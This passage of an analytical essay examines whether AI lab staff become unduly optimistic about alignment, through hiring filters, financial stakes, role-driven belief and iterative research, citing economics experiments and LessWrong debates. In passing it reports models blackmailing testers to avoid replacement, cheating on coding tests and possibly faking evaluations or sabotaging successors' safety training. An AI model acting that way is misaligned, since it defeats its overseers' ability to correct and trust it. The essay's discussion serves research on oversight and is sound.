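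Hogarth and Karelaia make the same point about business in general, using a model in which each potential founder has a true level of skill and an imperfect estimate of it. The estimates are right on average, but some people with too little skill think they have enough, so they enter and fail. Others have enough skill but think they don't, so they stay out. Observers see the failures but not the successful companies that the second group would have built. Hogarth and Karelaia show that too many people will enter even if everyone is underconfident, as long as people's judgments are fallible.

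For AI, this means that founders can be overoptimistic without being vain or acting in bad faith. It also means that some people who could have run an unusually careful lab may have wrongly decided not to. Honest error is a weaker explanation when entrepreneurs feel certain of success, because anyone who knows their judgment is fallible should allow for some chance of failure. Ordinary overconfidence probably strengthens the filter, but the business data do not show by how much.

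Founders of AI labs also get less feedback. A restaurant owner who overestimated demand usually finds out within a few years, but a lab founder might run a successful company for a decade before building a system that seriously tests whether alignment is as tractable as they thought.

### From founders to staff

Hiring can spread a founder's beliefs through a company. Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, showed that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action will attract employees with similar beliefs. For example, a founder might be convinced that researchers can make AI safe by fixing the faults in each model before they build the next one. Even if nobody values agreement for its own sake, she would prefer to hire people who agree with her, because she expects them to make better decisions without her. Candidates who agree with her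 would find the company's offers more attractive, because they expect it to succeed.

*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents a later model in which shared beliefs arise because employers screen candidates, candidates sort themselves, and employees learn together under a manager's direction. The first two are entry selection, and the third is a kind of membership change. Shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees, and in older and more successful firms where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions. They can survive turnover because replacements pass through the same filter.

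The same article suggests that people who credit a firm's success to its culture may have cause and effect backwards, since success can produce shared beliefs. Booming sales could make an AI company's staff very united, but those sales would be weak evidence that anyone can align a superintelligence.

Benjamin Schneider argued for a broader version of this idea in his 1987 presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, saying that the people in an organisation largely determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes his model as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. Organisations attract people who resemble their members, choose the most similar applicants, and lose the people who don't fit, so their staff become more alike.

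Mild preferences at three stages (applying, hiring and staying) can add up to a strong filter. In a hypothetical pool of 2,000 qualified people, half are hopeful about alignment and half are doubtful. Fifty of the hopeful people and twenty of the doubters apply to a lab, so 71% of applicants are hopeful. The lab hires twenty of the hopeful applicants and five of the doubters, which raises the hopeful share to 80%. If four of the hopeful recruits and two of the doubters later leave, the share reaches 84%. Hopeful people then outnumber doubters by more than five to one, even though no stage excluded doubters entirely.

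The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects had to choose between job offers from two organisations. The people who chose each organisation differed in their need for achievement but not in the other needs measured, and the study found only weak support for the attraction step. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined data on managers, professionals and technical employees, and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* used several waves of data and aimed to measure each step separately, because critical parts of the theory had not been tested.

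This research is about personality, though, and the worry is that labs sort people by belief. Shy and outgoing engineers can both work happily at Anthropic, but an engineer who thinks its research programme cannot succeed has a more direct reason to turn down a job on it. Sorting by belief could therefore be stronger than sorting by personality, but the personality studies can't confirm that.

### How well the models fit AI labs

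Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Founders of frontier labs often reject that assumption. Former colleagues say that Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, for example. Someone who trusts themselves more than the leaders of existing labs could found a lab even if they are doubtful about alignment.

The filter would then favour people who overrate their own trustworthiness, as well as people who overrate how tractable alignment is. Suppose the decision to found a lab depends equally on three independent judgments: how tractable alignment is, how much more careful the founders would be than rivals, and how much influence the lab would have on policy. If the founders overrate the whole project by 1.5 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, they will overrate each part by only about 0.9 of its own standard deviation. They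 would still be too optimistic about alignment, but less so than about the company as a whole.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. People who thought about starting AI labs in the 2010s often knew one another and had read the same arguments. If the errors of any two groups have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten starts the bad project falls from 82% to about 54%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 37%. With perfect correlation there is no filter, because either every group goes ahead or none does.

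Shared errors make the filter weaker and harder to detect. With a correlation of 0.5, the groups that go ahead still overrate the project by 1.5 standard deviations on average. But when one group goes ahead, the other groups also overrate the project, by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. A researcher who compared lab founders with friends who had declined to join them would see only about half of the founders' error, because the friends would share the rest.

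Founders can also confer before they act. If ten groups with independent errors pooled everything they knew and acted on the average estimate, their chance of starting the bad project would fall from 82% to less than 0.1%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 9%, since pooling cannot remove an error that everybody shares. But people have to be willing to move towards the average. Yudkowsky and Soares say they talked to many future lab leaders before the companies existed, and the companies were founded anyway. Bostrom and his co-authors note that people often still disagree after hearing and discussing the relevant facts. Conferring also achieves less among people who have already decided to start a company together, because few of them are doubters.

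Pay, skill and curiosity also affect who joins a lab. If hopefulness about alignment accounts for a tenth of the variation in how much people want to join, the keenest 16% of a candidate pool will be about half a standard deviation more hopeful than average, and their typical member will be more hopeful than roughly two-thirds of the pool. A lab made up of such people would be noticeably more hopeful than the pool but would still have many doubters. Other motives dilute the filter only if they are unrelated to hope, and people who love building things may also be more inclined to believe that building things solves problems.

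Worry about AI pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose that of 100 engineers, 30 think alignment is easy, 40 think it is difficult but doable, and 30 think it is close to hopeless. A lab's safety team might attract 3 from the first group, 20 from the second, and 6 from the third, who join for reasons other than solving alignment. Only 10% of the team thinks alignment is easy, compared with 30% of all the engineers. But among people who don't think it is easy, 23% of those on the team think it is close to hopeless, compared with 43% of the engineers as a whole. The team is therefore more worried than engineers in general but more hopeful than other worried engineers. Critics who call such a team optimistic and defenders who call it worried can both be right if they compare it with different groups.

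The filter should be strongest for founders. They can go ahead even if many others disagree, and their decision to start a lab depends heavily on what they expect it to achieve. They need investors, but those investors can back the company for profit without having any opinion on alignment. Someone who joins later is choosing a job at a company that will exist whether or not they accept, so they don't have to think that founding it was wise.

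Anthropic's growth has probably weakened the filter for the average employee, since a company of more than 5,000 people also needs accountants and salespeople. The filter may have weakened less for the senior staff who decide whether to train a more dangerous model. In Van den Steen's 2010 model, shared beliefs are strongest among the most important employees, so a company could employ thousands of doubters but have few among the people making such decisions. Anyone trying to measure entry selection would need to study senior staff separately and find out what they believed before they joined.

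## How working at a lab can change what people believe

Even if a lab ignored applicants' beliefs when hiring, its staff could end up more hopeful about alignment than the people it rejected, because the job can change what people think. Money, pride in the work, colleagues and access to secrets can make employees more hopeful without any evidence that alignment is tractable. The job also gives them evidence that outsiders don't have. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that workplaces change people, as Zarkesh later recognised.

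### Money and the wish to feel safe

The best-known economic account of a job changing a belief is *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, a 1982 article by George Akerlof and William Dickens about workers in dangerous industries. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their choices conflict with their beliefs. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, high wages attract people to hazardous jobs, dissonance then leads them to believe the jobs aren't hazardous, and so they don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

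Workers are better off denying a danger when the relief from fear is worth more to them than the protection they give up. In a simplified example, a worker faces a 10% chance of an accident that would cost $10,000. Equipment that prevents the accident will go on sale next year for $600. Buying it would save $1,000 in expected losses, a net gain of $400, but a worker who has come to believe the job is safe won't buy it. If a year of going to work afraid feels as bad as losing $700, believing the job is safe leaves the worker $300 better off. If the fear feels only as bad as losing $300, the worker is $100 better off facing the danger.

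An AI researcher may have even less reason than the factory worker to resist denial. The worker suffers most of the harm from a mistake about the factory. A researcher who is wrong about alignment shares the harm with everyone on Earth, and one person's opinion rarely changes what a company does. The researcher gets the comfort of a hopeful belief immediately, while the harm it does is tiny or falls mostly on other people. But critics outside the labs also suffer little from their own mistakes, so this argument doesn't show which side is mistaken.

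Evidence from real workplaces counts against widespread denial. In *Job Safety*, Viscusi describes data on 496 workers, which show that workers in more dangerous industries were more likely to consider their jobs dangerous. However, workers could rank industries correctly and still underestimate the danger in all of them. Miners might know that mining is riskier than clerical work and still think it half as risky as it is. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) offer a rival account to denial, in which workers learn about the risks on the job and quit if their experience is bad enough relative to the wage.

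Shares in the company may affect beliefs more than salary does. *Priors and Desires* presents a model in which people's beliefs change when what they stand to gain changes, even if their information stays the same. Only differences between outcomes matter, so adding the same sum to every outcome has no effect. An engineer might hold shares that would be worth $2 million if training continues and $200,000 if governments halt it. In the model, those shares could distort the engineer's beliefs about alignment, but a salary the engineer could earn anywhere wouldn't.

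*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) collects evidence that financial stakes affect sincere beliefs. In one experiment, Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain, even though they were paid for accuracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts of unrelated companies were, which suggests that the managers' confidence in housing was sincere. But optimists about housing may have been more likely to enter the mortgage business, so the experiment is better evidence that stakes change beliefs.

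### Identity and arguing for a side

Employees also have reputations and friendships to protect. Someone who has told family and friends that the job makes AI safer would find it painful to decide that it doesn't. Commitment can grow in small steps. Yang (2025) notes that people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. An employee who has defended one hurried release may find the next one easier to defend.

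High pay could weaken this effect. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people did a boring task and then had to convince someone else that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people paid nothing. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say something untrue, while $1 wasn't, so the people paid $1 came to believe what they had said. By that reasoning, an engineer who admits to working at a lab for the money has less need to believe that the work is good for the world.

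Comparing employees with outsiders can't show how strong these pressures are, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment solves that problem, and competitive debating provides it because organisers decide by lot which side each team must argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before they spoke. For a motion criticising free movement within the European Union, for example, they estimated how likely it was that a certain share of British survey respondents saw the Schengen Area as a bad deal for their country.

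Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe factual claims that supported its case. Their estimates of the chance that one side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own talent could not affect the result, also differed by about 6 points. Their donations to charities related to the motion hardly differed at that stage.

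The debate itself did little to bring the debaters' beliefs closer together. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap was about 5 points on facts and 8 on the other debates, and neither gap had changed significantly from before the debate. At the online tournaments, the factual gap the next day was still 80% of what it had been after the debate. The debaters had learned from their opponents, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts as the others but no less bias about who would win.

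Schwardmann and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more accurate. At the online tournaments, a more accurate answer gave debaters a better chance of winning a prize of €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The larger prize didn't reduce the factual gap. The gap on the other debates was smaller with the larger prize, at about 5 points instead of 9, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Many debaters passed up a better chance of €50 to report what they did, so they seem to have believed it.

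Negotiation experiments have found larger effects. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment in which pairs of people negotiated a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the award. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the evidence, and others only after making their predictions. Learning their role first widened the gap between the two sides' judgments by about one standard deviation, though a later replication found roughly half that effect. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A person who joins a lab before studying alignment closely may be in a similar position to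 a participant who learned their role before reading the evidence.

In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated the same case and could earn money or course credit for accurate predictions. Plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and the actual award was $30,560. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who didn't do the exercise. Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier work that telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Neither negotiation experiment compared small rewards for accuracy with large ones, so they show only that the bias persists when rewards are modest.

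These experiments show that a role can change people's sincere beliefs within minutes, even when they did not choose it. They are less useful for estimating the effect of working at a lab. If working at a lab had the same effect as arguing one side of a debate, it would explain about a third of the twenty-point gap between employees and outsiders in the earlier example. The real effect could be larger, because employees have years to get used to a position and more to lose by abandoning it. It could also be smaller, because many safety researchers are employed to find faults in models, which might make them more pessimistic. Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect only about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies, and it varied a lot between topics.

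### How denial spreads among colleagues

Friends at work can make a belief more comfortable just by sharing it. Bénabou describes a less obvious influence among colleagues that works even if nobody wants to conform or has private information. In his model, a group works on a joint project and everyone sees the same good or bad news about it. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. People in denial enjoy feeling hopeful in the meantime, but they also waste effort on a failing project.

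Denial is more likely to spread among colleagues when one person's denial hurts the others, a pattern Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". At a bank full of toxic loans, a colleague who ignores the bad news and buys more loans deepens everyone's losses. Accepting the truth then means accepting that colleagues are making things worse, so denial becomes more tempting. In a sales team during a mild recession, by contrast, a colleague who ignores the bad news and keeps selling still brings in some money, which makes the news less painful and easier for the others to accept.

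Bénabou also works out when the same group could settle into either realism or denial. Let H be the project's value after good news and L its value after bad news, with L below zero when persisting does harm. Let q be the initial chance of good news, and d the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. Both cultures are possible, for people with a certain range of attachment to hope, if

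(1 − q)(H − L) < d × (−L).

The left side measures how attractive it is to believe good news if colleagues would carry on regardless. The right side measures how much colleagues' denial harms a person. If that harm is large enough relative to the attraction, denial can sustain itself.

For example, suppose a project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and good news has an 80% chance. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If 90% of each person's result depends on colleagues, the right side is 9 and the condition holds. If only 30% does, the right side is 3 and the condition fails. In the 90% case, suppose also that the effort of carrying on lowers each person's payoff by 0.5, and that people value hopeful feelings about the result 12% as much as the result itself. Someone surrounded by realists would then lose 0.30 by denying bad news, while someone surrounded by deniers would gain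 0.30, so two labs with identical staff and evidence could end up with opposite beliefs.

In the model, beliefs spread mostly from managers to workers. A manager's reckless investment can put a worker out of a job, while a worker's excess enthusiasm does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to share their managers' illusions than managers have to share theirs. People who have committed themselves may also not want to listen to critics, because bad news that comes too late to change the decision only takes away their hope.

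Frontier labs resemble the organisations that Bénabou considers most at risk. They work on new and complex technology that could be hugely profitable or disastrous, and many employees have shares, specialised skills and reputations tied to the company. But people outside the labs can't escape the danger of extinction either, so the mechanism could also encourage the public to ignore it. The pressures specific to a lab come from the careers and money its staff would lose if the project stopped.

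The model also assumes that everyone has seen the bad news. Evidence about alignment is more ambiguous, and an employee who continues after a worrying result may simply interpret it differently. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they leave out companies whose staff ignored similar warnings and turned out to be right.

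### Secret knowledge and Leo Gao's account

People with access to secret information can stop learning from people without it. Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said this happens to officials who are given highly classified intelligence. They soon come to think everyone without access is a fool. After two or three years, they discover that the intelligence is often wrong or incomplete, but by then they are used to dismissing advice from anyone who hasn't seen it. When Ellsberg urged Henry Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them.

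A 2026 LessWrong discussion applied Ellsberg's description to AI labs. Leo Gao, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, had written that reasoning about safety research at labs was "extremely distorted", and that people should consider this before deciding where to work. One commenter said the Ellsberg passage closely matched their own experience. They added that most lab employees had been there for less than two or three years, so by Ellsberg's timetable few would have learned the limits of what they know.

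Several readers asked Gao for examples. One was already inclined to believe him, but pointed out that newcomers might not recognise such distortion when it happened to them. Gao answered with a list of pressures:

- Researchers have an incentive to work on capabilities, or on things that help capabilities or can go into a product.
- If a method already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it could eventually fail.
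- People come to see the company's speed and success as good in themselves, which he thought was especially bad at Anthropic.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments.
- They easily justify their work by its small effects on something big, and neglect more ambitious projects.
- They overrate knowledge inside the labs and underrate work done elsewhere.

Gao also said that typical lab employees often underestimate both how fast capabilities will improve and how alarming alignment failures will be, a pattern that outsiders could check. He didn't think this was a coincidence. If he is right, employees' greater access to evidence isn't making their predictions accurate. Another commenter replied that many people outside the labs also underestimate progress in capabilities, so that error alone doesn't show that labs distort judgment.

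Gao's testimony has some weight because he was giving an unflattering description of his own profession. But he lists general pressures without identifying particular projects where someone drew the wrong conclusion. His testimony would be more convincing if it included a case where a team dismissed an objection that proved correct, with records showing why they dismissed it. His audience was also likely to agree with him. One commenter who shared his view worried that the claim would win applause on LessWrong whether or not there was good evidence for it.

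Gao conceded that LessWrong has its own distortions, "in kind of the opposite direction", and thought its users would benefit from trusting their eyes a little more. He recommended spending time in both environments and trying to correct for both, though he later added that he considered LessWrong much closer to sane. The commenter who had worried about applause objected to looking for truth between the two camps, because people can make themselves look moderate by choosing which extremes to stand between, and because one side may simply be right.

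The same commenter's more basic objection was that outsiders can hardly measure how distorted a lab's thinking is, and that lab employees can make almost the same accusation against LessWrong. Each side then relies on what it already believed. The commenter guessed that the labs were much worse, and that a capable, uncommitted person who investigated for long enough would agree, but acknowledged that such an investigation would be very hard. Impressions from either side can't settle the dispute, because the experiments on negotiators suggest that people notice bias in their opponents but not in themselves. Comparing both groups' forecasts with what later happens would be a fairer test.

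### Why learning and persuasion look alike

To an outsider, learning from results at a lab looks much like being persuaded by colleagues. Either way, a person's beliefs change after they join, and they can sincerely give reasons for their new views. Colleagues also come to agree, whether because they have seen the same results or because they spend time together.

A list of real results may not show whether an employee became more optimistic by weighing the evidence fairly or by discounting bad news. For example, an employee might start with a 60% belief that alignment will be solved in time, then see five encouraging test results and five discouraging ones. Each encouraging result is 1.5 times as likely if alignment will be solved as if it won't, and each discouraging result is equally strong evidence the other way. An impartial person would return to 60%. An employee who gave the discouraging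 results only half weight would end up just over 80%, and could cite the five encouraging results to explain the change.

Bénabou describes an experiment by Eil and Rao in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how their intelligence or attractiveness ranked in a group. They adjusted their beliefs almost correctly after good news but too little after bad news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on the person. Researchers may likewise find it easier to be impartial about someone else's safety method than about one they have spent years developing.

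Access to secrets can also change what employees compare their models against. A commenter on Gao's post suggested that lab employees may consider their public models very well aligned because the private ones are much worse. An employee who has watched an unreleased model lie constantly might be impressed by one that lies only occasionally. That comparison would justify believing that the second model is better, but not that it is safe.

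To justify moving from 60% to 80% confidence that alignment will be solved, a person needs evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely if it will be solved as if it won't. Evidence only 1.5 times as likely would justify moving to about 69%, and something other than the evidence would have to explain the remaining 11 points. Few people can put exact numbers on such evidence, but they can explain what they saw and why they would have been less likely to see it if alignment weren't going to be solved.

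Evidence should also change only the beliefs it bears on. A successful test of a method for detecting deception is a reason to think alignment is more tractable, but not to trust the company's leaders more or think less of its critics. If all three opinions shift in these directions during an employee's first year, loyalty is a more likely explanation than the test.

An employee's optimism is more credible if evidence could have weakened it. If they say before an experiment that a failure would lower their confidence, and they do become less confident when it fails, others have good reason to take their later optimism seriously. Others don't have that reason if the employee stays confident whatever the result. Employees who can't publish their results can still apply this test by writing down their expectations before seeing the results.

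## Does a preference for iterative, empirical research go with optimism?

Frontier labs rely heavily on iterative alignment work, in which researchers test safety methods on current models, fix what fails, and repeat with stronger models. If this work attracts optimists, or makes people optimistic, a lab could end up with an optimistic staff just by offering it. The method depends on the hopeful assumption that people will notice failures in time to correct them. But some very worried researchers use the method without expecting that assumption to hold for long.

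### How the iterative loop works

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes the main parts of the loop at Anthropic:

1. An AI auditor puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI system scores the result.
2. Researchers, with growing help from AI, read the transcripts to find out what went wrong.
3. They train the model on new examples and rewards aimed at the fault.
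4. They test it again, and check whether it really behaves better or has only learned to recognise a test.
5. They repeat the process with the next model.

In early 2025, most leading models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. Leike reports that fairly simple training reduced this kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and that it has stayed there.

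AI systems can now run much of the loop themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, the agents searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and tried to improve its scores. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker fixes. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests can measure success, so their result shows how fast the loop can run with a reliable score but not what happens without one.

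### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, contains the best-known argument against relying on iteration. People survive the failures of weak AI systems and can learn from them, but they may not survive the first serious failure of a system that is able to take over the world. Alignment therefore has to work the first time anyone runs such a system, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Practice on weaker systems helps only if its lessons carry over to that first try.

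Soares writes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that he expects a system's abilities will leap ahead once it becomes generally intelligent, and many of the good properties that researchers had checked will break. People might also have little time to practise on systems near human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to the best ones.

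In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argued that humanity probably survives if people can see problems and fix them. Catastrophes happen mostly in worlds where this process fails, for instance because AI improves too quickly or hides its faults, so he concluded that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those worlds.

Wentworth's argument implies that optimism about the loop can be a reason not to work on it. Suppose the loop has a 60% chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is 23%, and 87% of that comes from worlds where the loop fails. Halving the 5% risk through more iterative work would lower the total by 1.5 percentage points. Theoretical work would do as much good by cutting the 50% risk to about 46%. Someone who thinks theory can achieve that has no special reason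 to prefer experiments, even if they expect the loop to work, while someone very worried about catastrophe may still choose experiments if they doubt that theory can.

Defenders of iteration reply that the leap may never come. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review by a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher, argues that developers don't need GPT-3's safety methods to work on GPT-5.4, because they only have to manage the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next one. The reviewer wrote in April 2026 that no sharp leap had arrived, even though labs were already using AI heavily in their own research. A commenter answered that danger can rise suddenly even if capability rises smoothly. Several models in a row might be harmless and pass every test, and the next one, only slightly more capable, might pass because it has learned to fake the results.

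In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith tied the idea of a first critical try to the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He thought people could plausibly avoid ever giving a single system that much power, but that it would be harder to keep many systems from having it together. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith considers how to make a system behave well even when it could get away with going rogue. His plan starts with getting the system to follow instructions when it has no such opportunity. The good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where it does.

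Sam Bowman of Anthropic offered a more practical reply in *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay about the first AI systems to reach roughly human level. Bowman proposed that labs build many largely independent checks so they can catch and correct a misaligned model if they produce one. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

The strength of this proposal depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose half of all new models have a dangerous fault, and each of three checks catches 80% of such faults. If the checks are independent, all three miss a fault 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and the chance of missing no faults in ten generations of models is 96%. If instead one faulty model in ten has a fault that none of the checks can detect, but each check still catches 80% of faults overall, that chance falls to 59%.

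Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, defended iteration in the comments on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He expects each generation of models to help align the next, because a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can supervise it while its values form. He cited an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger model. Another commenter thought the experiment worked because people and AI were still good at different things, and that this won't help once AI is better at everything.

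Hubinger agreed that the main hope was using each model to help align the next. But he thinks a misaligned model could defeat this plan without being able to take over the world. If people use it to design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and make the successor loyal to itself. If he is right, the first critical try comes earlier than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, when a lab hands over safety research that its staff can no longer check. Hubinger also expects the gap between one model and the next to grow. A commenter disputed this, because capability on benchmarks has risen roughly in a straight line.

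### What eight DeepMind researchers thought in 2022

Two months after Yudkowsky published his list, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team anonymously gave their opinions of it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The summary puts nine of the 43 arguments under "most agreement", four under "most disagreement" and 16 under "most controversial". The other 14 appear under none of these headings.

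The researchers largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems might first appear only in dangerous settings. They disagreed that humanity needs a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a few people to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided over whether many alignment problems would stay hidden until systems passed some threshold of intelligence, a question that matters a great deal for iterative research.

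Four of the eight commented on the "first critical try" argument, and all four mostly agreed with it. Two of them also called it misleading, and another thought that getting alignment right might depend on holding back a system's capabilities until researchers were ready. One researcher thought the team could prepare for problems that appear only in dangerous settings by first creating and studying similar problems in safer systems. So people at a frontier lab could accept much of the case against iteration and still see a use for experiments.

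The survey can't show whether lab researchers were more hopeful than others, because it covered only part of one team and no other group took it. The researchers also often agreed with an argument as written but thought it mattered less for the overall risk than Yudkowsky did. The organiser suggested asking about agreement and importance separately in future. More than a year later, the organiser had not repeated the survey but guessed that opinions were about the same or had moved slightly towards disagreement.

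Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since expressed a more hopeful view than many in the field. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

### Leike and Hubinger on the same evidence

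Jan Leike was already optimistic in December 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. The Longterm Wiki summarises his essay from that month, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, as a case for cautious optimism. One of his arguments was that checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, so people can supervise systems that do things they couldn't do themselves. He also thought researchers only had to align a system good enough to take over alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly. In July 2023, he discussed a plan to do this in four years in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

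In early 2025, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on coding tests, and he was nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. By January 2026, he felt the memo looked worse in hindsight, and he was more optimistic than ever. He based this mainly on the audits, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the models released in May 2025. OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

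Leike's change of mind looks more like learning than persuasion, because he became less hopeful when models behaved worse and more hopeful when they improved. But researchers also use the audits to decide what to fix, so audit scores may improve more than general behaviour does. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* noted that Opus 4.5 still cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time when told not to.

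Leike himself reported a more basic gap. His team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise difficult tasks whose results are hard to judge, but made little progress. In the same essay, he said researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

Hubinger published his essay in November 2025, two months before Leike's, after circulating a version inside Anthropic. Leike was one of the colleagues he thanked for comments. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* agrees that current models are quite well aligned, but breaks the remaining danger into three parts. In early 2024, Hubinger had given each a probability of being a catastrophic problem:

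- He gave 5–10% to a model becoming misaligned just from learning to predict text. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5%.
- He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. Researchers had seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to spot.
- He gave 20–25% to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training could reward a model for gaining power and money, and then for hiding its goals. Labs had done little of it yet, so the lack of trouble said little about the risk.

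Good results therefore raised Hubinger's hopes about the part of the problem they tested much more than about the rest. His estimate of the extinction risk ten months later showed that he was still worried.

Leike and Hubinger work at the same company, see much of the same evidence and both plan to have AI do most of the alignment research. They differ mainly on the order of events. Leike expects researchers to be able to read and judge a human-level AI researcher's work, since it is in their own field, and so to hand over the harder problems safely. Hubinger thinks some of those problems may arrive before that handover is possible. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) combined parts of both views, finding that more capable models are better aligned on several measures but that alignment isn't improving as fast as the stakes are rising.

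### Four explanations for a link

If researchers who prefer iterative work are more hopeful on average, the reason could be any of the following, or several at once.

| Explanation | Example | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism leads people to the method | A student expects failures to be visible, so she joins a team that fixes them | Students' views before they choose a field predict which one they choose |
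| The method makes people optimistic | A researcher sees one fix after another succeed | Researchers assigned to experiments at random become more hopeful than those assigned to theory |
| Distrust of abstract argument causes both | An engineer ignores predictions of doom and also finds theoretical research pointless | The link disappears among people who trust abstract argument equally |
| Labs have the models | A theorist joins a lab, where colleagues are already hopeful, and starts running experiments | Experimenters are no more hopeful than theorists within labs, or outside them |

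Experiments can make people too optimistic even if researchers report every result honestly, because researchers tend to pick problems where they can measure success. Yudkowsky complains in his list that the field rewards work on which success is easier. If measurable faults make up half the danger, a team that fixes 90% of them has removed only 45% of the danger, but its record shows a 90% success rate.

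Some experiments should make researchers less optimistic. Researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately given faults, to study problems that haven't yet arisen naturally. Hubinger wants more of this work, partly because it can produce evidence "that the hard problems are real" and persuade others to invest in solving them. A commenter replied that a good experiment should also be able to show that the problems aren't real. A lab that studied mostly model organisms could make its staff more pessimistic, so the effect of empirical research on optimism depends on which experiments people run.

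The way people explain their views gives some support to the idea that distrust of abstract argument leads to optimism. Gao complained that lab employees trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. The LessWrong reviewer complained that much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which are hard to test against current models. But a consistent sceptic would also distrust the argument that today's methods will keep working on systems nobody has built, and so would be uncertain about superintelligence rather than hopeful. Distrust therefore explains optimism only if people apply it more strictly to pessimistic arguments than to optimistic ones.

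### People who break the link

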